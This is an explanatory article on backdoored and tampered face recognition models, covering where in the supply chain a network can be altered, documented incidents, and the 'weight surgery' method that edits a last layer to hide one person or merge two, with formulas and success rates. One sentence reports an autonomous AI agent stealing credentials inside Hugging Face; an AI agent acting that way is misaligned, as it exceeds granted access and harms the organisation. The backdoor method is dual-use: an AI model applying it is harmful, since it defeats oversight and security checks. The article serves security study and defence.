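# Backdoored and tampered face recognition models: how a system can fail to recognise chosen people, and what that means for surveillance

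## How face recognition decides, and what a conditional failure is

Face recognition software judges whether two images of a face show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to compare travellers with their passport photos, and police forces use it to search photographs and live camera feeds for people they want to find. Nearly every current system relies on deep neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. A training process adjusts the weights using examples, and nobody can easily tell from them how a network will treat a particular face.

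Someone who can change the training data or the weights can produce a face recognition network that recognises almost everybody correctly but fails for one person, or for anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses. Security researchers call a deliberate fault of this kind a backdoor. Tampering is a wider term for any unauthorised change to a model or its training data. Where such a fault can occur, and whether anyone would notice it, depends on the steps between the camera and the decision.

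### From a street camera to a decision

*SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study from the security company Thales and the French research institute Inria, describes how a face recognition system processes a camera frame, which could come from a camera above a shopping street. The frame passes through a chain of components, three of which are separate neural networks. A detector finds each face, draws a box around it and marks five points on it, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. An alignment step then rotates and scales the face until the eyes sit at fixed positions in a small square picture. Alignment can improve accuracy. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a rise from 98.87% to 99.63% when the developers of FaceNet, a widely copied face network, added this step.

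Some systems next run a liveness check, also called antispoofing, in which another network scores whether a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a printed photograph or a replayed video. Phones and door locks need this check. Street surveillance has less need for it, because passers-by rarely hold up a picture of someone else. The face module of *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for city-wide camera surveillance, goes from detection and alignment to comparison without a liveness check.

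The feature extractor turns the aligned picture, 112 by 112 pixels in Le Roux and colleagues' set-up, into 512 numbers called the embedding. Together, these numbers can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. No single number stands for the width of a nose or the colour of the eyes. To train the extractor, developers attach a temporary last layer that holds one reference arrow for each person in the training set. They adjust the weights until each image's arrow lies close to its own person's reference and, by a set margin, away from everyone else's. They then remove the temporary layer, and the remaining network gives similar directions to images of the same person, including people who never appeared in the training data.

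The new image is the probe. The stored images or embeddings that the system compares it with are the gallery. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings x and y:

s = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine similarity, s, runs from 1 for arrows in the same direction, through 0 for arrows at right angles, to −1 for arrows in opposite directions. The system declares a match if s exceeds a threshold. *City Sentinel* uses a threshold of 0.35, which its designers found by experiment. It corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees.

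Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512. A wanted woman's gallery image gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a street image of her gives (0.8, 0, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so their similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers, 0.48 + 0 + 0 = 0.48. That is above the threshold of 0.35, so the system sends an alert. A stranger's image gives (0, 0.28, 0.96), which scores 0.224 against the gallery image, so there is no alert. Suppose someone then alters the extractor so that the woman's street images also come out near (0, 0.28, 0.96). She now scores about 0.224 too. The comparison and the threshold still work correctly, but the extractor has given them the wrong numbers, so the system sends no alert, just as it would for a stranger.

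### Thresholds and ordinary errors

Any face recognition system, tampered with or not, can make two kinds of error. A false match treats two different people as the same person, and a false non-match fails to match two images of the same person. The false match rate and false non-match rate measure how often each happens at a given threshold, and moving the threshold to lower one raises the other. Le Roux and colleagues give figures for an untampered version of MobileFaceNet, a compact network. At a threshold that accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people, it misses 7.3% of pairs that show the same person. At a threshold that accepts one in 10,000, it misses 15.3%.

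Thresholds differ from network to network, so a number like 0.35 means little without the error rates it produces. A false match rate of 0.1% is a common reference point. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022) adopts it because most security applications require that very few impostors be accepted, and *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks* (2023) takes the same figure from a recommendation by Frontex, the EU border agency. Keeping false matches this low means the system regularly misses true matches, so one more missed person is hard to spot.

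Poor footage makes that background rate of missed matches much higher. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, took police-style mugshots and shrank some of the probes until the eyes were about five pixels apart. They kept the threshold that suited the good images. As quality fell, the share of enrolled people the system correctly identified as enrolled dropped below 2%, while it still rejected nearly 100% of the people who were not in the gallery. An operator would see very few alerts, even though nobody had tampered with the system.

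### Four uses of one score

Verification, searching and grouping all use the same similarity scores (*ScoreShield*, 2026), so a change to the extractor affects all three at once, though the consequences differ a good deal between them.

One-to-one verification checks a claimed identity, such as whether a traveller is the person in the passport they present. The system makes one comparison. If the result is a false non-match, the gate stays shut and the traveller complains, so the error is noticed.

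In a one-to-many search, an investigator submits a probe, such as a still from a robbery, and the system compares it with every entry in the gallery. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019) distinguishes two modes. In investigation mode, the threshold is zero and the software returns a ranked list of candidates for a person to review. In identification mode, the threshold is above zero and the software drops candidates who score below it. The same altered extractor might therefore hide someone in identification mode but leave them at rank 12, for example, on an investigator's list, depending on how far the embedding has moved.

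A live watchlist runs such a search on every face that passes a camera, against a gallery of people an authority wants to find. Most passers-by are not on the list, so the system must be able to report no match. The *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018) imitates this by enrolling 3,000 of 5,319 test identities and treating the rest as unknown. Its error measures apply to whole searches. The false positive identification rate counts unknown people who set off an alert, and the false negative identification rate counts enrolled people whom the search misses. At a false match rate of 0.1% per comparison, a gallery of 3,000 people would produce about three false matches for each passer-by who is not on the list. A watchlist therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a passport gate, and a stricter threshold means more misses. These misses go unnoticed because no alert appears and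 no one was expecting one.

Linking compares sightings with each other, so it needs no gallery of known people. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) gives the example of a security service that follows an unidentified person from one street camera to the next. If the extractor places that person's embeddings far apart, each sighting looks like a different person and the service loses track of them.

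### Conditional failure

A conditional failure is an error that occurs only when a chosen condition holds, while ordinary performance stays almost unchanged. Zehavi and colleagues write this down for the case where the condition is a person's identity. Let M(x₁, x₂) be 1 if the original system matches two images and 0 if it does not, and let M̂ be the altered system. For a target person c, the alteration works if

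- the average of M̂(x₁, x₂) is close to 0 when both images show c, and
- the average of M̂(x₁, x₂) is close to the average of M(x₁, x₂) when the images show other people.

Researchers report the two requirements separately. The attack success rate is how often the altered model makes the intended error in test cases that meet the condition, and benign accuracy is its accuracy in all other cases. The blurred mugshots fail the second requirement because they make recognition worse for everyone. Meeting that requirement lets an altered model pass an acceptance test.

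It is most useful to sort these failures by the condition that triggers them, because the condition determines what a person on the street has to do to go unrecognised and what a tester would have to look for.

The failure can depend on who the person is, in which case any ordinary photograph of the target produces the error. The target doesn't need to wear anything special or know about the change. Zehavi and colleagues call this a shattered class, because each image of the person matches only itself. They also describe the reverse, merged classes, in which the system treats two people as the same person.

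The condition for a failure can be a trigger, which is something visible in the image. Researchers have used glasses and other accessories, facial expressions and particular lighting as triggers. A trigger can work for anybody who has it, but it stops working once it is gone, for example when a border officer asks a traveller to take off their glasses.

An altered network could miss people of one sex, age band or ethnic group more often than others. This is the hardest case to tell from an unintentional defect. Similarity scores already vary between demographic groups in untampered systems, as Pangelinan and colleagues point out, so a gap in error rates does not prove tampering.

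Much of the backdoor research on faces concerns impersonation, where an intruder wants the system to accept them as somebody else. Le Roux and colleagues study only impersonation and explicitly exclude evasion. For a watchlist, the main worry is that the system will fail to find people, and results on false matches do not automatically apply to misses.

### Two things it is easy to confuse with

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that an untouched model gets it wrong. NIST (2025) classifies this as an evasion attack, which changes the input to a finished model, whereas poisoning changes the training data or the model itself. Kilany and Mahfouz make the same distinction. Either kind of attack can involve an object such as a pair of glasses. Printed glasses can fool a clean network if the pattern exploits an existing weakness, and plain reading glasses can trigger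 a backdoor. Running the same image through a trusted copy of the model is a better way to tell the two apart than looking at the object. If the error disappears, the deployed model is the likely cause.

NIST's definition of backdoor poisoning assumes a pattern in the test image as well as in the training data, so it doesn't cover a network that fails on every natural photograph of one person without any such pattern. NIST's broader category of model poisoning does cover changed weights, but a buyer who tested only for suspicious patterns would be unlikely to find this fault.

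Deleting someone from a watchlist also stops alerts, and it takes far less skill than altering the extractor. But because the extractor still works, searches of other galleries still find the person, investigators can still link the sightings, and restoring the entry fixes the problem. If the extractor has been altered, the watchlist entry can remain complete and correct, and an audit of the database will find nothing missing. Adding a new photograph doesn't help if the network also places that one far from the person's other images.

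### Where the idea came from, and why early results mislead

The idea took shape in 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published *BadNets*. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and then checks it on their own images. They built a street-sign classifier that passed such checks but misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carried a particular sticker. Four months later, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) did the same to a face classifier, with a pair of reading glasses as the trigger. In *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, Dumford and Scheirer (2018) changed the weights of a trained face network directly, without altering the training data.

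The poisoned face classifier of 2017 was a closed-set system, which assigned each image to someone on a fixed list of people. A door system for 200 employees might work like that, but a watchlist system has to perform open-set recognition, which means handling people who were not in the training data. Zehavi and colleagues and Le Roux and colleagues both complain that most backdoor work on faces has used closed-set classifiers.

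An attacker who backdoors a classifier can target a label, so training only has to tie the glasses to the label "chief executive". In an open-set system, the layer that held the labels has been removed, the people in the gallery may all be new to the network, and the operator picks the threshold after training. The backdoor therefore only works if it moves embeddings far enough to cross a threshold the attacker did not set. When a closed-set classifier with no "unknown" option fails to recognise someone, it gives someone else's name, which a colleague may notice, whereas a watchlist system returns no match.

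Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that attacks that worked on basic classifiers performed poorly on open-set recognition. They needed a specially designed training objective to implant an effective backdoor. A 90% success rate against a fixed list of names therefore can't be used to estimate how often a watchlist would miss somebody. This result isn't reassuring, though, because Le Roux and colleagues later got triggers into open-set extractors with poisoned data alone.

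## Who could alter a model, and at what point

Many people handle a face recognition network or its training data between the collection of the first photograph and the network's installation on a server in a police control room. What each person could alter depends on when they have access. For example, poisoning a training set takes a different kind of access from controlling the training itself, and different people have each kind.

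### From the training photographs to the operator's server

A developer starts with a large set of face photographs, each labelled with the person it shows. Developers often get these sets from somebody else, so websites, labelling contractors and hosting services may all have handled the pictures. An intruder at this point only needs to change some of the images or labels. In the version that Le Roux and colleagues tested, the intruder adds a trigger to a fraction of the images, sometimes changes their labels too, and takes no part in the training. This gives the intruder less control, because the developer may throw out the altered pictures and the intruder can't test the finished network before it goes into use.

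Training needs expensive hardware and a lot of time, so some developers pay another company to do it. That company chooses the data, can rewrite the loss function (the formula whose value is minimised during training) and can test the model as often as it likes before delivery. Le Roux and colleagues assumed this level of access for one version of an attack meant to make the wearer of a trigger resemble many enrolled people at once. The customer receives a finished file and can judge it only by how it performs.

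Many developers download a trained network instead of doing large-scale training themselves. Zehavi and colleagues explain that public models are attractive because they are free, accurate and scored on standard benchmarks, and matching them would take strong hardware and huge datasets. Reuse also means that one altered file can reach many products. In the scenario Zehavi and colleagues study, an intruder downloads a good public model, alters it and uploads it as an improved version. The intruder needs some photographs of the target but doesn't need to see the watchlist or know who else is on it. The intruder can't choose who downloads the file, so this is a poor way to reach one particular police force. But a supplier who downloads it may build it into products for agencies that have never heard of the site it came from.

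Developers often fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it further on pictures like those it will process in use, such as passport photographs. They commonly freeze most of the network and retrain only the last layers. The alteration that Zehavi and colleagues designed to make one person unrecognisable also changes only the last layer. An engineer who compared the altered file with the public original, number by number, would therefore find a pattern of differences that honest fine-tuning could also produce. The uploader could claim that the change improves performance on some task or makes the model more resistant to adversarial examples. Zehavi and colleagues add that users may wrongly believe so limited an edit couldn't hold a backdoor. They also found that several people could alter the same model this way at different times, without knowing of each other, and their changes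 would barely interfere.

A supplier then combines the extractor with a detector, search software and perhaps a liveness check, which may come from different companies. Le Roux and colleagues tested 20 such combinations under 15 attack scenarios and concluded that one backdoored network is enough to compromise the whole system. They showed this only for impersonation, but it means a buyer has to ask where every network in the product came from.

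The supplier's access usually continues after the sale. An audit by the US Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) describes a contract that the FBI gave to the biometrics company Idemia NSS in June 2018, worth up to $87.5 million over one year and four optional years. Idemia NSS was to maintain and upgrade the algorithms behind four kinds of biometric search, including face. An agency that tests a model when buying it, but installs upgrades without repeating the test, knows rather little about the model it is running.

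The last opportunity to alter a model comes when its file is on the operator's own server. Dumford and Scheirer compared their attack to a rootkit, malicious software that gives an intruder lasting, hidden control of a computer. They assumed that the intruder had already broken in and gained administrator rights, which they thought reasonable given the state of computer security. The intruder needs no training data. Their method made random changes to some of the weights in one layer, tested each changed network on a set of images, and rejected any that lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy or more on everyone else. The intruder does need to know the system's normal error rates, which Dumford and Scheirer suggest could come from published figures or from watching the system at work. Their altered networks wrongly accepted an impostor, but someone with the same rights could presumably install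 the last-layer edit instead and cause missed matches.

The failures in the table are those that the access would allow, whether or not anyone has demonstrated them at that point.

| Point in the model's life | Access needed | What the intruder must know | Failures possible | Who else handles the model or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected training data | Ability to change images or labels | Which dataset the developer will use | Mainly those that depend on a trigger | Data collectors, labellers, hosting services |
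| Outsourced training | Control of data, loss function and weights | Roughly how the customer will test | Any: a person, a trigger or a group | Cloud provider, customer |
| Published weights | An account on a sharing site | What the target looks like | Any, for whoever adopts the file | Sharing site, other developers |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, and a reason to change them | What the target looks like | Missing one person, or confusing two people | Contractor, supplier |
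| Supplier's integration and upgrades | The supplier's build or update system | How the components fit together | Any, in any of the networks | Subcontractors, resellers |
| File on the operator's server | Administrator rights | The system's normal error rates | False acceptance, or missing one person | IT staff, maintenance contractors |

### Who would want to, and who could

People outside the system have the most obvious motives. Zehavi and colleagues mention hiding from airport cameras that look for wanted people, using somebody else's passport, and appearing to be on another street when a crime took place. But a fugitive who uploads an altered model can only hope that the right agency's supplier uses it. Breaking into the server is more direct, and an outsider who can do that can also do damage in many other ways.

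Supplier staff have far better access. An engineer who prepares an upgrade can change the weights in the normal course of work, and a colleague who inspects the new weights won't be able to tell what the change was meant to do. Most such engineers would have no reason to hide a particular person, so the more likely danger is that someone bribes or threatens one of them, or steals their login.

The operator's staff know who is on the watchlist, and some of them have administrator rights. An officer who wants to protect a friend could delete the friend's entry, so altering the extractor makes sense mainly for an insider who expects an auditor to check the list.

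A state could have both a strong motive and good access. It might want its intelligence officers to cross another country's border under false names without being recognised. It may be able to put pressure on a company within its jurisdiction, and it can wait years for the result. This is why buyers worry about a supplier's nationality, which is a fair reason to inspect a product closely but is not evidence that anybody has altered a model.

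### What has happened outside the laboratory

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a face recognition model in use contained a backdoor. Zehavi, Le Roux, Dumford and their colleagues were experimenting on networks they had altered themselves. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a missed match leaves an operator with nothing to investigate, and outsiders seldom get to examine the software. None of the documented incidents below involved the weights of a face model.

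The best-known dispute about software with hidden origins concerns fingerprint matching. In 2017 BuzzFeed News reported that the FBI and over 18,000 other American law enforcement agencies were using fingerprint software that contained code from Papillon, a Russian company that works closely with Russia's security services. Its sources were documents and two former employees of Morpho, the French company that supplied the software. Both men said that Morpho had deliberately kept the code's origin from the FBI. Neither had worked on adding the code to the product, but both said they had talked to engineers who did. BuzzFeed News also saw an unsigned copy of a licence dated 2 July 2008, which let the French company sell the combined product as its own technology and required both sides to keep the agreement secret.

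The companies did not fully explain where the code came from. Idemia, formerly Morpho, said the technology was "almost entirely developed and manufactured in France or in the United States". It admitted that two components contained other companies' source code but refused to say whose. Papillon would not discuss the licence but insisted that its code had no back door. The FBI said it had completed appropriate security reviews before using the software.

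One of the two men, Philippe Desbois, had joined a lawsuit against Morpho's parent group. In *United States Of America et al v. Morpho S.A., et al*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarised a central claim, that the defendants had passed off "prohibited Russian technology" as French. The licence included a declaration that, as far as Papillon knew, the software held no undisclosed back door. According to Government Technology, the whistleblowers alleged in the lawsuit that neither the French firm nor any government agency had independently verified this declaration. In its *Order Granting Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Third Amended Complaint With Prejudice*, the court dismissed the case and barred the whistleblowers from filing the same claims again. BuzzFeed News reported that the judge ruled mostly on technical points, such as a lack of detail about the allegedly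 false claims for payment, and that the whistleblowers appealed.

Nobody showed that the fingerprint software had a backdoor, and the case for suspecting one rested on Papillon's connections. Ties to an allied country can also raise suspicion. In 2009 John Kline, a member of the House Intelligence Committee, warned the FBI about the same bidder because the French government owned part of its parent company. The affair does make it plausible that a police agency could use a biometric product for years without knowing who wrote all of it. Banning a named supplier may not solve that problem. In 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using products from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, but it later said that the order did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

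The evidence is much firmer for model-sharing sites, where researchers have repeatedly caught people distributing harmful files. The security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, containing malicious code that the site's own scanner had not flagged as unsafe. The company thought they looked like a trial of a new technique. According to *nullifAI*, an incident note from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the find dates from February 2025 and Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of hearing about them.

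In May 2026 somebody copied the description of a real OpenAI model almost word for word and added a script that stole passwords from Windows computers. The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). It showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer considers that figure almost certainly inflated. A high download count is therefore a bad reason to trust a face model. The script also collected the keys and tokens that engineers use to log in to servers and cloud services, which could give a thief the kind of access that Dumford and Scheirer assumed an attacker would have.

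Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site that November and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. The scan looked for hidden programs and poisoned instructions in language-model files, so it does not show how many face models have altered weights. One of the two people responsible uploaded files containing a dormant program, and only later changed the accompanying instructions so that the model would ask users to run it. A developer who checked the instructions at the first download would have missed the change. Düzgün could remove the malicious parts without changing the weights. The same cleaning would not fix a backdoored face extractor, because its fault is in the weights.

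An intruder inside a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face could in principle replace a model that developers already trust. In a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an autonomous AI agent system stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported no evidence of tampering with public models.

The clearest case of people altering a face recognition system in use comes from Buenos Aires, where they altered its records. The city ran live face recognition from 2019 until March 2020 to look for fugitives. Its security minister assured a judge, Andrés Gallardo, that nobody could add other people to the list. Gallardo ordered a forensic search of the ministry's computers. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *The Twisted Eye in the Sky Over Buenos Aires* (2023) reports that the specialists found records for 15,459 people who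 were not in the national database of wanted persons. Somebody had also deleted data by hand 356 times and removed the associated logs. Two police forces that answered to rival governments signed the findings jointly, which makes it less likely that they were invented for political reasons.

The specialists could not establish who made the deletions or whom they affected. Seventeen users had administrator rights, and at least six user accounts did not belong to a real person. Someone may therefore have removed wanted people from the list to protect them, but nobody has shown that this happened.

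The model itself received much less scrutiny. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) reports that the system, which is still suspended, relied on proprietary software that no independent body had audited. The city refused to tell Gallardo which company had supplied the algorithm, although Biometric Update, a trade publication, had reported in 2020 that it was NtechLab. The specialists could compare the watchlist with the national database and count the differences. To check the extractor in the same way, they would have needed a trusted copy from its maker, but the court could not identify the maker.

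## Making one person unrecognisable by editing the last layer

In January 2023, Zehavi and colleagues described "weight surgery", a way to make a face recognition network fail on one chosen person without retraining it. Someone who has the model file and some photographs of the target computes a single direction in the embedding space, then changes the last layer of the feature extractor so that no embedding has any component in that direction. The calculation takes almost no time and needs no photographs of anybody else.

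An edit this crude might be expected to damage recognition for everyone. It mostly doesn't, because of how a trained network arranges faces.

### The direction that a person's images share

Training gives images of the same person similar directions, so that person's embeddings form a cone around a central direction, which Zehavi and colleagues find by averaging the embeddings. The cones of different people are nearly at right angles to each other. In ordinary space, only three directions can all be at right angles to each other, but 512 dimensions have room for an enormous number that are almost at right angles.

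These cones are wide. *Damnatio Memoriae* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026), a study of retraining networks to forget people, shows pairs of photographs of the same person from separate occasions with similarities between 0.62 and 0.74, or angles of roughly 52 to 42 degrees. If many images of one person each have a similarity of 0.7 to the others, each image is about 33 degrees from the centre of the cone. Each differs from the centre in a different direction because the pose, lighting or expression differs, but the images have the central direction in common.

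Zehavi and colleagues compare the edit to flattening a globe onto the plane of its equator, with the target's cone around the north pole. Points close to the pole land all around the centre, so two images that were neighbours on either side of the pole now point in opposite directions. A cone near the equator hardly changes. They illustrated this with a small network that sorts handwritten digits and uses embeddings of only three numbers. After they flattened the space along one digit's direction, images of that digit pointed every way around a circle, while the other nine digits stayed in fairly tight bunches.

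Suppose a network turns each face image into three numbers, and the first is 0.8 for every image of a wanted woman. One image gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and another gives (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their similarity is 0.64, all of it from the first number. If an edit sets that number to zero, the images become (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6), and their similarity falls to 0. Two images of a man that give (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.96 before and after the edit. In a real network, the direction the woman's images share is a mixture of all 512 numbers, so an inspector wouldn't see a column of zeros in the embeddings.

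The last layer of most feature extractors is a table of weights, or matrix, which the network multiplies by the output of the layer before. Removing a direction is also multiplication by a matrix. Two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one, so an attacker can combine the edit with the existing weights, and the altered file has the same layers and number of weights as the original. The simplest version of the edit leaves a mathematical trace that a defender can test for, but Zehavi and colleagues also describe a version that avoids that test.

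### What the edit does to a score

Zehavi and colleagues give an equation for how the removal changes the similarity of two images. Let s be the similarity before the edit and s′ the similarity after it. Let φ be the latitude of the two images on the globe, measured from the equator. Then

1 − s = cos²φ (1 − s′)

The height of an image above the equator is sin φ. Call this b. It is the part of the embedding that lies along the removed direction, and cos²φ equals 1 − b². Substituting this and solving for s′ gives

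s′ = (s − b²) / (1 − b²)

The numerator subtracts the similarity that came from the shared direction. The denominator accounts for both embeddings being shorter. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the remaining components count for more than before.

For the target, take s = 0.7 and b² = 0.7. These are equal when a person's images share only the central direction, because all of their similarity then comes from that direction, which contributes b times b. The new similarity is 0 / 0.3 = 0, a score typical of two strangers. Zehavi and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the operator's threshold, but this hardly matters, since any usable threshold is well above 0.

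For somebody unrelated to the target, with s = 0.7 and b = 0.1, the new similarity is 0.69 / 0.99, or about 0.697. The drop is usually even smaller. In 512 dimensions, b² averages 1/512 for a randomly chosen direction, which corresponds to a b of about 0.044 and a new similarity of 0.699. People who look like the target have a larger b, so their similarity falls more.

The equation assumes that both images sit at the same latitude. If they don't, and their components are b₁ and b₂, the general form is

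s′ = (s − b₁b₂) / √((1 − b₁²)(1 − b₂²))

A clear frontal photograph might have a larger component along the target's central direction than a blurred profile. If the similarity between the two photographs came entirely from that direction, it still falls to 0, because s then equals b₁b₂.

Consecutive frames from one camera share pose, light and expression as well as the person's identity, so they might have a similarity of 0.97. With b² = 0.7, the edit lowers that only to 0.9, and the system would still link the two frames. At the threshold of 0.35 that *City Sentinel* uses, two images of the target would need an original similarity above 0.805 to match after the edit, which a passport photograph and a street image would rarely reach. The edit therefore does little to stop an operator from following somebody across one camera's view, but it should stop the system from linking those images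 to images from the next camera or to a watchlist photograph. Öztürk and colleagues exclude pairs of images from the same moment from their definition of forgetting, partly because ordinary tracking software can link them without recognising a face.

### Tests on FaceNet

Zehavi and colleagues tested the edit on a popular open-source version of FaceNet, using its two sets of weights. One was trained on the face photograph collection VGGFace2 and the other on a similar collection, CASIA-WebFace. They measured benign accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test with 3,000 pairs of images of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. They also used SLLFW, a harder version in which the different people look alike.

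The targets came from a third collection. For each attack, Zehavi and colleagues used nine tenths of the target's photographs to calculate the direction and kept the rest for testing. They counted how often the altered network classified two test photographs as showing different people, using every possible pair. They ran 100 attacks in each setting, choosing the target at random each time, and averaged the results. The table also includes their second edit, which makes two people match each other.

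| Training set and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after hiding one person | Success at hiding | Accuracy after merging two people | Success at merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace, LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2, SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace, SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

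Hiding one person barely reduces accuracy for everybody else. On LFW's 6,000 pairs, the unaltered VGGFace2 network makes about 39 mistakes, and the edit adds about two. In one setting, accuracy went up slightly.

Hiding worked better on SLLFW (99.48%) than on LFW (97.41%) because of the threshold. For each test, Zehavi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the other pairs. The strangers in SLLFW look alike, so its best threshold is stricter, and two images of the target have to be more similar to match. A stricter threshold makes any network miss more true matches, so the edit doesn't account for all of the difference. The results would be easier to interpret if the paper had reported how often the unaltered network missed the same pairs.

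The researchers then targeted the ten celebrities with the most photographs in the collection. They expected the network to recognise these people especially easily, making them hard to hide, because many training sets consist of celebrity photographs from the internet. The attack's success rate ranged from 97.02% for the actor Logan Lerman to 98.31% for Margot Robbie, and benign accuracy never fell by more than 0.10 percentage points. Celebrities are a sensible stress test, but a fugitive is much less likely to appear in a network's training data, and the randomly chosen targets came from the same collection as the celebrities.

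A person's chance of staying hidden can also be lower than the success rate per pair of images, because a surveillance system may compare many images of her. If a watchlist holds one photograph of the target, cameras capture her on 20 separate occasions, and each comparison independently fails 97.41% of the time, there is about a 59% chance that all 20 fail and a 41% chance that at least one triggers an alert. With five photographs of her on the watchlist, a single sighting would have about a 12% chance of matching at least one. Real failures are not independent, since the same odd camera angle might help or hurt several comparisons, and a watchlist would use a stricter threshold than the LFW test. Still, anyone relying on the edit to avoid cameras for months would be taking a bigger risk than a 97% success rate suggests.

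### Ten edits in one file

To test whether separate attackers would interfere with each other, Zehavi and colleagues made all ten celebrities unrecognisable to one network. They made the edits one after another, each time treating the network as if it had not been edited before.

Benign accuracy fell from 99.35% to 98.87%, or about 29 more mistakes in 6,000 pairs. The lowest success rate among the ten celebrities was 96.39%, and no celebrity's rate was more than 1.01 percentage points lower than when that person's edit was made alone.

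The edits interfere so little because the cones are nearly at right angles. Removing Margot Robbie's direction barely changes Logan Lerman's cone, so the next edit can still target it easily, and that edit doesn't restore Robbie's direction. Backdoors that depend on training are usually more fragile, because a network that learns something new tends to lose some of what it learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

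An attacker can hide only a limited number of people, because each edit removes one dimension. Ten edits remove every mixture of the ten directions as well as the directions themselves, so anyone whose own central direction lies close to one of those mixtures also becomes harder to recognise. In theory, 512 edits would remove every dimension, but the network would become noticeably worse long before that. Benign accuracy is still close to 99% with ten people hidden, so an investigator who finds one hidden person in a model cannot assume that there are no others.

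### Making two people match

The second edit merges two people by removing the direction in which they differ, rather than the direction that one person's images share. This is like turning the globe until one person's cone is directly above the other's, then flattening it so that both land in the same place.

Suppose the two people's cones are at right angles, so that an image of one has a similarity of 0 with an image of the other, and that two images of the same person have a similarity of 0.7. Along the direction that separates the two people, one person's images have a component of about 0.59 and the other's about −0.59. For a pair of images that mixes the two people, the product b₁b₂ is therefore −0.35, and the general formula gives a new similarity of 0.35 / 0.65, or 0.54. For two images of the same person, b₁b₂ is +0.35 and the new similarity is also 0.35 / 0.65, so the scores no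 longer distinguish the two people.

But 0.54 is lower than 0.7, so the merged cone is wider than either original, and some pairs inside it fail to match. Zehavi and colleagues therefore also stretch the space along the centre of the merged cone, which narrows the cone. In the example, the right amount of stretching brings every pair back to 0.7. Too much stretching would distort the space for other people, so the attack's success trades off against benign accuracy.

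The merged pairs included people no human would confuse. The altered network classified images of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98.47% of the time. The rate was 98.46% for Rihanna and Jeff Bezos, 98.32% for Barack Obama and Elon Musk, and 98.14% for Anthony Mackie and Margot Robbie. When one network contained all four merges, their success rates ranged from 97.91% to 99.07%, and benign accuracy was 98.98%. Randomly chosen pairs averaged only 94.82% on the same test, so looking different does not protect two people from being merged.

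These figures improved between versions of the paper. *Manipulating Weights in Face-Recognition AI Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2023), a short commentary on the first version, quotes a success rate of 91.51% for Freeman and Johansson. Zehavi and colleagues said their June 2024 revision improved the merging edit. The results for hiding single celebrities barely changed, from 96.97%–98.29% to 97.02%–98.31%.

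Merging is much more sensitive to the threshold than hiding is. On SLLFW, which has a stricter threshold, merging's success rate fell to 77.48% for one set of weights and 67.52% for the other. Zehavi and colleagues suggest that an operator could weaken the merging edit by using pairs of lookalikes to choose the threshold. This would not help against hiding, which became more successful at the stricter threshold. A watchlist operator who raises the threshold to avoid false alerts would probably make merged people easier to tell apart but a hidden person harder to find.

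The two edits also suit different crimes. Two people who have been merged can use each other's passports, and both still pass checks with their own documents because images of the same person still match. Merging a wanted man with someone else does not hide him from the system, though. His face should still match his own entry on the watchlist, and the other person's face would now match it as well.

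### The earlier random search

In 2018, Dumford and Scheirer searched randomly for weights to change, without a formula for choosing them. They wanted the network to accept an impostor, so their results should be compared with the edit that merges two people rather than the one that hides a person.

The researchers began with a small network that reads handwritten digits, and had some success with almost every digit and layer they tried. They then tried ResNet-50, a much deeper network trained on VGGFace2. This network turns each image into an embedding of 2,048 numbers, and it compared each new image with the average of 100 images of the person it was supposed to show. They altered 1% of the first layer's weights at a time and tested each altered network on about 10,000 images. About 200 attempts took 12 to 18 hours.

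Dumford and Scheirer tried 150 combinations of impostor and target, with 300 to 400 attempts for each. They called a result plausible if the network accepted the impostor more than 15% of the time while its accuracy on everyone else stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. They called it successful if the network accepted the impostor at least 40% of the time. Of the combinations, 38% gave plausible results and 15% gave successful ones. A few altered networks accepted the impostor up to 75% of the time.

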